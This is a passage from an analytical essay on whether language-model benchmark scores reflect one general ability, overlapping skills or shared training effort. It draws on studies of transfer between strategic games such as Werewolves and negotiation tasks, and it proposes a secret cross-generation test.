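If one ability explains the scores, models should rank about the same on a negotiation or game they haven't been trained on as they do on exams, apart from noise. Each new generation of models should also do better on that task without anyone working to improve it. Training on one strategic task should raise scores on other strategic tasks no more than on exams with equal loadings on the general factor.

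If tasks overlap in small skills, a new task would cluster with the tasks whose skills it shares. A card game with arithmetic scoring would cluster with mathematics. A strategic cluster would appear if games and negotiations shared skills that exams seldom use, such as keeping track of what the other side knows.

The shared-effort explanation gives the least reason to expect good performance on new tasks. A model's exam scores would not predict its performance on a strategic task that its developer had ignored, and models would improve on that task only once someone trained for it. Strategic scores could still cluster if only some developers trained on games and negotiations, because any gap between groups of models can make scores cluster.

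He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, come closest to testing this within strategic tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on three games, including Werewolves, in which some players hide their roles, and held back three games of the same type. Against a stronger opponent, the model's win rate rose from 33 to 81 per cent on the practised games and from 39 to 54 per cent on the held-back games. A second run with the same training method reached 51 per cent on the held-back games early on but then fell to 38, no better than the untrained model. Ten shorter runs averaged 46 per cent.

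He and colleagues also entered the models in a tournament of 17 games. Outside the hidden-role games, the models improved only at bargaining games, and only at two of the three model sizes. Their results in bluffing games and games of simultaneous choice didn't change significantly. Practice at deceiving and detecting deceivers therefore did not noticeably improve bluffing. This is hard to reconcile with a broad strategic ability that training raises, and fits better with a modest overlap between similar games. Hua and colleagues, whose work He and colleagues summarise, similarly found that across six kinds of negotiation and coordination, training in one helped another most when the two had a similar structure.

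For models already on the market, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into the training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which would make separate abilities look more common than they are. Shadarevian and colleagues' newly generated card games come close to what Epoch AI proposes, and skill carried over to them, but only the rules were new, since cards, bets and bluffs appear in many texts.

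A better test would give several generations of models the same secret task, built from unfamiliar elements. Scores would rise with each generation if the models had one shared ability, and stay flat if their skills were separate. If the skills overlapped, scores would rise less, by an amount that depended on how much the task had in common with what developers were training on at the time.
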